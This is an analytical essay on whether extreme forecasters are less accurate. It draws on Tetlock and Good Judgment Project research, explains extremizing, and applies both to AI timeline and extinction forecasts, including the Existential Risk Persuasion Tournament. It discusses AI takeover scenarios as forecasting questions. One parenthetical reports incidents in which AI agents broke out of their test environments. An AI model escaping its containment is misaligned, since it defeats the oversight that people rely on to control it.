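Atanasov and Himmelstein tested whether more extreme forecasters were less accurate, using 515 people who worked alone. They counted only each person's first forecast on a question, because attentive forecasters move towards 0% or 100% as the answer becomes clearer. People whose first forecasts were more extreme tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was −0.19 when extremity and accuracy were measured on the same questions and −0.15 when they were measured on different ones. Both are negative because lower Brier scores are better. The second correlation is the better guide because it doesn't depend on luck with a particular set of questions, but it means that extremity accounts for only about 2% of the variation in forecasters' scores.

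More extreme forecasters also had better discrimination (a correlation of 0.32), and their calibration was not significantly worse (a correlation of 0.05). The first correlation may be inflated, because the paper also describes discrimination as a comparison of confidence in correct and incorrect forecasts, which can favour extreme probabilities. The Brier scores don't have this problem. The bolder volunteers probably knew more, or at least knew when a question was easy.

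Atanasov and Himmelstein also measured how far each person's first forecasts were from the group's combined forecast. People who strayed further were much less accurate. The correlation between distance and error was 0.57 on the same questions and 0.52 on others. Denrell and Fang likewise found that bold forecasts went with poor accuracy among economists. Only one of the two studies measured extreme probabilities, and it found that they went with slightly better accuracy.

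Nate Silver correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. Denrell called him a good predictor but not a bold one, because many others were saying much the same thing less precisely.

Forecasters with more extreme probabilities also tended to be further from the consensus (a correlation of 0.30), which hid some of the advantage of extremity. A calculation from the published correlations suggests that, among people equally far from the consensus, the correlation between extremity and a worse Brier score would be about −0.4 on new questions, instead of −0.15. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's own statistical models, which included many measures together, extremity was also one of the most useful measures after distance from the consensus. The most accurate forecasters tended to agree with the group about which way a question would go, but with more confidence.

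This advantage may depend on how the researchers calculated the consensus. An average of many forecasts is usually too cautious, so a more extreme forecast on the same side of 50% may well be closer to the truth. Atanasov and Himmelstein had already moved the consensus somewhat towards 0% or 100%, and they note that moving it further might have left individuals with little or no benefit from being more extreme.

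### Why a group's average should be more extreme

Pushing an average towards 0% or 100% to make it more accurate is called extremizing. Atanasov and Himmelstein's consensus used a constant, *a*, of 1.5. A common formula, where *p* is the average probability, is:

**Extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)**

When *a* is 1, the average doesn't change. When *a* is 1.5, an average of 70% becomes about 78%, 90% becomes about 96%, and 30% becomes about 22%. An average of 50% stays at 50% because it favours neither side.

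The main justification for extremizing is that forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds twice and reach about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Extremizing that average with *a* = 2 gives the right answer. If both forecasters had read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 70% would already be right. A value of 1.5 suits a case in between, where some of the evidence overlaps.

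Random errors also make averages too cautious. If the best estimate is 98%, a forecaster can be too high by at most two points but too low by far more, so errors tend to pull the average towards the middle.

Moore and colleagues list several papers from the Good Judgment Project that develop these methods. In one, Satopää and colleagues (2014) adjust the forecasts according to how much information the forecasters share.

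Extremizing doesn't justify individuals in exaggerating their own forecasts, because one person's forecast should already reflect everything that person knows. It can also make a group overconfident if its members all rely on the same theory, because their agreement may look like many separate reasons for confidence when there is only one.

### Why hedgehogs did worse in 2005

These results may differ from Tetlock's partly because different kinds of people took part. Tetlock studied established experts, some of whom had public reputations and theories to defend, while the Good Judgment Project mostly recruited volunteers. Atanasov and Himmelstein think the fox-hedgehog scale may still help identify accurate forecasters among experts. Few of the volunteers may have been strong hedgehogs, which would make the effect of being one hard to detect. Some volunteers may also have known which answers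 on the scale would make them look good, since by 2011 Tetlock's book had been out for six years and the project recruited partly through science blogs.

The tournament's questions also covered shorter periods. Half lasted 81 days or less, while Tetlock's experts forecast one, three or five years ahead. A grand theory of history gives little guidance about the next three months, so hedgehogs may have had fewer chances to apply one. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because foxes also did better on the shorter-term questions in Tetlock's 2005 study.

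Another difference is that the experts in 2005, as Moore and colleagues note, lacked rewards for accuracy, training in probability, practice, and quick, clear feedback. The tournament's forecasters could see their Brier scores on a leaderboard, and many also received training. Training was assigned at random, so its effect is the best evidence for any of these explanations, although it doesn't show whether hedgehogs benefited more than foxes.

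The two studies also measured success differently, since Tetlock's correlation was with calibration and the later ones were with overall accuracy. Most people in the tournament were fairly well calibrated, and the best forecasters stood out mainly through better discrimination, so a habit that damages calibration could do little to change the final scores. But in Tetlock's 2005 results, foxes were better at discrimination too, so the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation.

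The explanations based on feedback and calibration are compatible. If regular scoring and training remove most overconfidence, hedgehogs lose the habit that hurt their accuracy most in Tetlock's 2005 study, and their disadvantage should shrink. On this account, Tetlock's result would still apply to experts whose confident predictions nobody scores. To test this, researchers would need to recruit established experts, ask them questions about the next several years, and give only half of them regular scores.

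## What the finding says about confident AI forecasts

Few people who make confident predictions about advanced AI have their forecasts scored regularly, which puts them in much the same position as Tetlock's experts. But Tetlock's result was about extreme probabilities, and a startling forecast about AI doesn't always contain one. A forecast can be moderate or extreme whether it is a timeline forecast (when AI will reach a stated level of ability) or a doom forecast (the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

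### Early dates and extreme probabilities

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects very capable AI very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" "will likely arrive at some point in 2027". They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. These are bold forecasts, but a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, the middle of that range, still leaves a 50% chance that such AI arrives later or never.

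Readers often miss this distinction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the group's best-known work, describes a future in which AI overtakes people in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AI won't overtake people that year, and the median is 2030.

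Forecasting a specific date with near certainty leaves little room for error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025).

Yudkowsky is now nearly certain about the outcome but gives no date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They mean the title literally, as The Spectator's *The end is nigh* points out. But the forecast is conditional, so a reader could accept it and still expect superintelligence to take fifty years or governments to prevent it.

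Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, is near the other end. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (The "zero concerns" of the headline were about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.)

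The Forecasting Research Institute collected numerical forecasts, which LeCun's remark and the book's title don't provide, from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, a moderate probability. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave an extreme one, 0.12%.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

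Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A threefold delay matters, but the other groups' errors were much larger.

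In December 2024, the median answer in a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, as most correctly expected that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment so far.

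Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many were single figures without probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for those. The comparison shows which way people erred, but is much weaker evidence of how overconfident they were.

Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought was absurdly fast, came closer than the cautious forecasts did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest one in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

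These misses continue an older pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began in 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks, and again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress even more, so specialists have not always had the advantage that Todd found.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

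The best data with actual probabilities come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of only superforecasters or only specialists, and finally joined mixed groups. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

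Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. According to Longterm Wiki, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

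By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
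| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The specialists were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. On these questions, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to predict change, as well as knowledge of AI.

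Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, much as in Tetlock's 2005 study. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, but it would have done badly on the four AI results.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't show whose views on long-range risk to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The tournament therefore doesn't support accepting the superforecasters' low figure for extinction because of their good record, or the specialists' higher one because they did better on AI.

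### Why a 2% forecast can be overconfident

The Brier score treats a 2% chance that something will happen the same as a 98% chance that it won't. A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.95 on that question, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%.

Giving a dramatic event a near-zero probability can be overconfident, but people seldom see it that way because doubting that much will change sounds modest. In many fields that doubt is also usually right. Hedgehogs in the 2005 study lost accuracy partly by predicting upheavals that did not come, and a forecaster who has learned from this will tend to put dramatic events near zero. In a field that is changing quickly, the same habit produces confident mistakes. Forecasting 2% instead of 20% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is below 11%.

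Forecasters who expect rapid progress can make this mistake too. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. By November, a report by METR, which tests AI systems, had led Lifland and colleagues to conclude that the speed-up was about 1.7. METR's estimates are very uncertain, so the model may still have been right.

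A single miss at 2% proves little. Four misses look much worse, but the results in the table were not independent, so multiplying their probabilities together greatly exaggerates how badly the forecasters did. Multiplying gives about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening using the superforecasters' probabilities, and about one in 500 using the specialists'.

### Why a run of correct AI calls is weak proof of skill

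Most AI milestones depend on how fast the underlying models improve. A faster trend raises scores in mathematics, coding and reading together, and probably revenue too. Todd says a big reason for the slow forecasts was uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. Todd often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. One judgement about the trend therefore decided many of the forecasts.

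Suppose ten milestones all depend on whether one trend continues. A skilled forecaster has an 80% chance of judging the trend correctly, and a guesser has a 50% chance. Whoever judges it correctly gets all ten milestones right. The skilled forecaster is therefore only 1.6 times as likely as the guesser to have a perfect record (80% divided by 50%). A reader who gave a forecaster a 10% chance of being skilled should raise that to 15% after seeing a perfect record. If the milestones were independent, each success would multiply the odds by 1.6, and the reader should go from 10% to 92%.

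When the outcomes are only partly linked, a standard formula gives a rough idea of how many independent tests they are worth:

**Effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Here *n* is the number of outcomes and *r* is the average correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, ten outcomes are equivalent to about 1.8 independent tests, and a thousand are still equivalent to slightly less than two.

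This applies equally to wrong calls, so the superforecasters' four AI misses may be little more evidence than a single miss. Misses from different years are stronger evidence, because later forecasters could have learned from earlier misses. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's contests, in the 2022 tournament and in many of the forecasts that Todd reviewed, so a general bias towards caution is likely. This record is much weaker evidence that any particular optimist has skill, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will be right until progress slows.

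### Distrusting a forecast because a hedgehog made it

Some critics of doom forecasts point to how sure the forecasters are. "Don't mistake conviction for correctness," writes Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, who also objects to the reasoning itself. Anyone who wants Tetlock's study to support that kind of distrust needs three premises:

1. The author of the doom forecast is a hedgehog.
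2. Hedgehogs' extreme probabilities are unreliable on this subject, as they were in Tetlock's study.
3. This is reason enough to distrust the forecast, whatever arguments the author gives for it.

A critic can argue in a circle for the first premise, calling someone a hedgehog because the forecast is extreme and then distrusting the forecast because a hedgehog made it. The label needs separate evidence, such as answers to Tetlock's questionnaire or a record of ignoring contrary evidence. Yudkowsky argues from one central theory, and his nanotechnology forecast was badly overconfident. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer common questions about every chapter, but that doesn't rule out the label, since a hedgehog can answer objections at length without lowering a probability.

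LeCun fits the description of a hedgehog about as well. Park Ji-eun (2026), reporting for the Korean site iNews24, quotes him calling an AI takeover science fiction and arguing that a suddenly all-powerful AI cannot appear, because AI improves gradually in many areas. He too draws a confident conclusion from one big idea. If this thinking style is a reason to distrust forecasts of near-certain doom, it is also a reason to distrust forecasts of near-certain safety.

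The AI Futures Project behaves more like a fox. It combines several models, publishes its mistakes and revises often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opens with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But several of the methods in its November update rely on the same recent evidence of acceleration at one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Other forecasters think the group has moved too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but does not show that automated research would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts at everything. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.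 Tetlock's findings can't settle a dispute between moderate probabilities like these.

### Whether the 2005 pattern applies to AI

AI commentators resemble Tetlock's experts in some ways. Many have public reputations and theories to defend, and they make long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where hedgehogs did worst. But the Good Judgment Project found almost no disadvantage for self-described hedgehogs, and its more extreme forecasters were slightly more accurate. Tetlock's 2005 evidence also covered forecasts of no more than five years, in fields where most things stayed the same.

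Researchers know little about how forecasting ability carries over from one subject to another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that superforecasters' skill does not necessarily transfer to other domains, and Tetlock says in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* that the effects of calibration training transfer only modestly. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones.

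The second premise therefore supports some discount on extreme doom forecasts, but nobody knows how large it should be. The same uncertainty weakens the opposite argument, that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they are good at predicting elections. Tetlock himself called using his 2005 book as grounds for ignoring experts a "dangerous misreading".

### What is left after a discount

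Even if the first two premises are true, they give no reason to conclude that the risk is near zero. Tetlock's experts were badly overconfident when they gave a probability of 90%, but the events they predicted still happened more than half the time. The Guardian makes a similar point about Yudkowsky and Soares, that someone can be an overconfident "serial doom-monger" and still be right.

A heavily discounted forecast can still have some influence. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, then meets a theory that implies 95%. If the reader gives the theory a 10% chance of being right, and would otherwise stay at 5%, the new estimate is 14%. The same calculation applies to sceptics, and a small allowance for error matters more, in proportion, when the original probability is tiny. Someone who starts at 0.12% and gives a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% is correct should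 move to about 1.1%, roughly nine times the original figure.

The weight the theory deserves depends on the argument for it. But most readers cannot check every technical step and have to rely partly on what they know of the author, so The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* goes slightly too far when it says that the only question that matters is whether the book's claim is correct. Still, an author's thinking style is only a rough guide to whether an argument is sound, and readers should give it less weight as they become able to judge the argument directly.

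A December 2025 review published by Lawfare names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If a reader is 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to each question and treats the answers as independent, the chance that all three are right is 73%. To reach 95%, the reader would have to be more than 98% sure of each. Someone who thinks a single fact settles all three questions could reject this calculation, but would then have to be nearly certain of that fact.

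Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of overconfidence in "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", the opening chapter of *Resources for Introduction*, the first online supplement to their book. They separate things that nobody can forecast, such as exactly when superintelligence will arrive, from things they consider predictable, such as how it would end. The distinction is sound. We can easily predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing which moves the champion will play. But it is hard to know which kind of question one is facing, since many of Tetlock's hedgehogs also believed that they were making easy calls.

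### Why doom forecasts cannot earn a calibration record

Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Survival so far doesn't test the book's claim either, because the claim is about what happens once someone builds superintelligence.

Even a clear outcome might provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would be only 1.25 times as likely under the sceptics' 0.12% forecast of catastrophe as under the concerned group's 20%. A near-certain forecast is easier to refute. If someone builds superintelligence and people survive it, that outcome would be about twenty times as likely under a 1% forecast of extinction as under a 95% one. But this evidence would arrive only after superintelligence had been built, when the warning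 could no longer help.

Researchers can score the disagreements that come earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 22 participants to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and would most change their minds about the danger. The next questions from the 2022 tournament also resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The answer will be evidence about who understood the pace of AI, though a forecaster who was right about that could still be wrong about whether anyone survives it.
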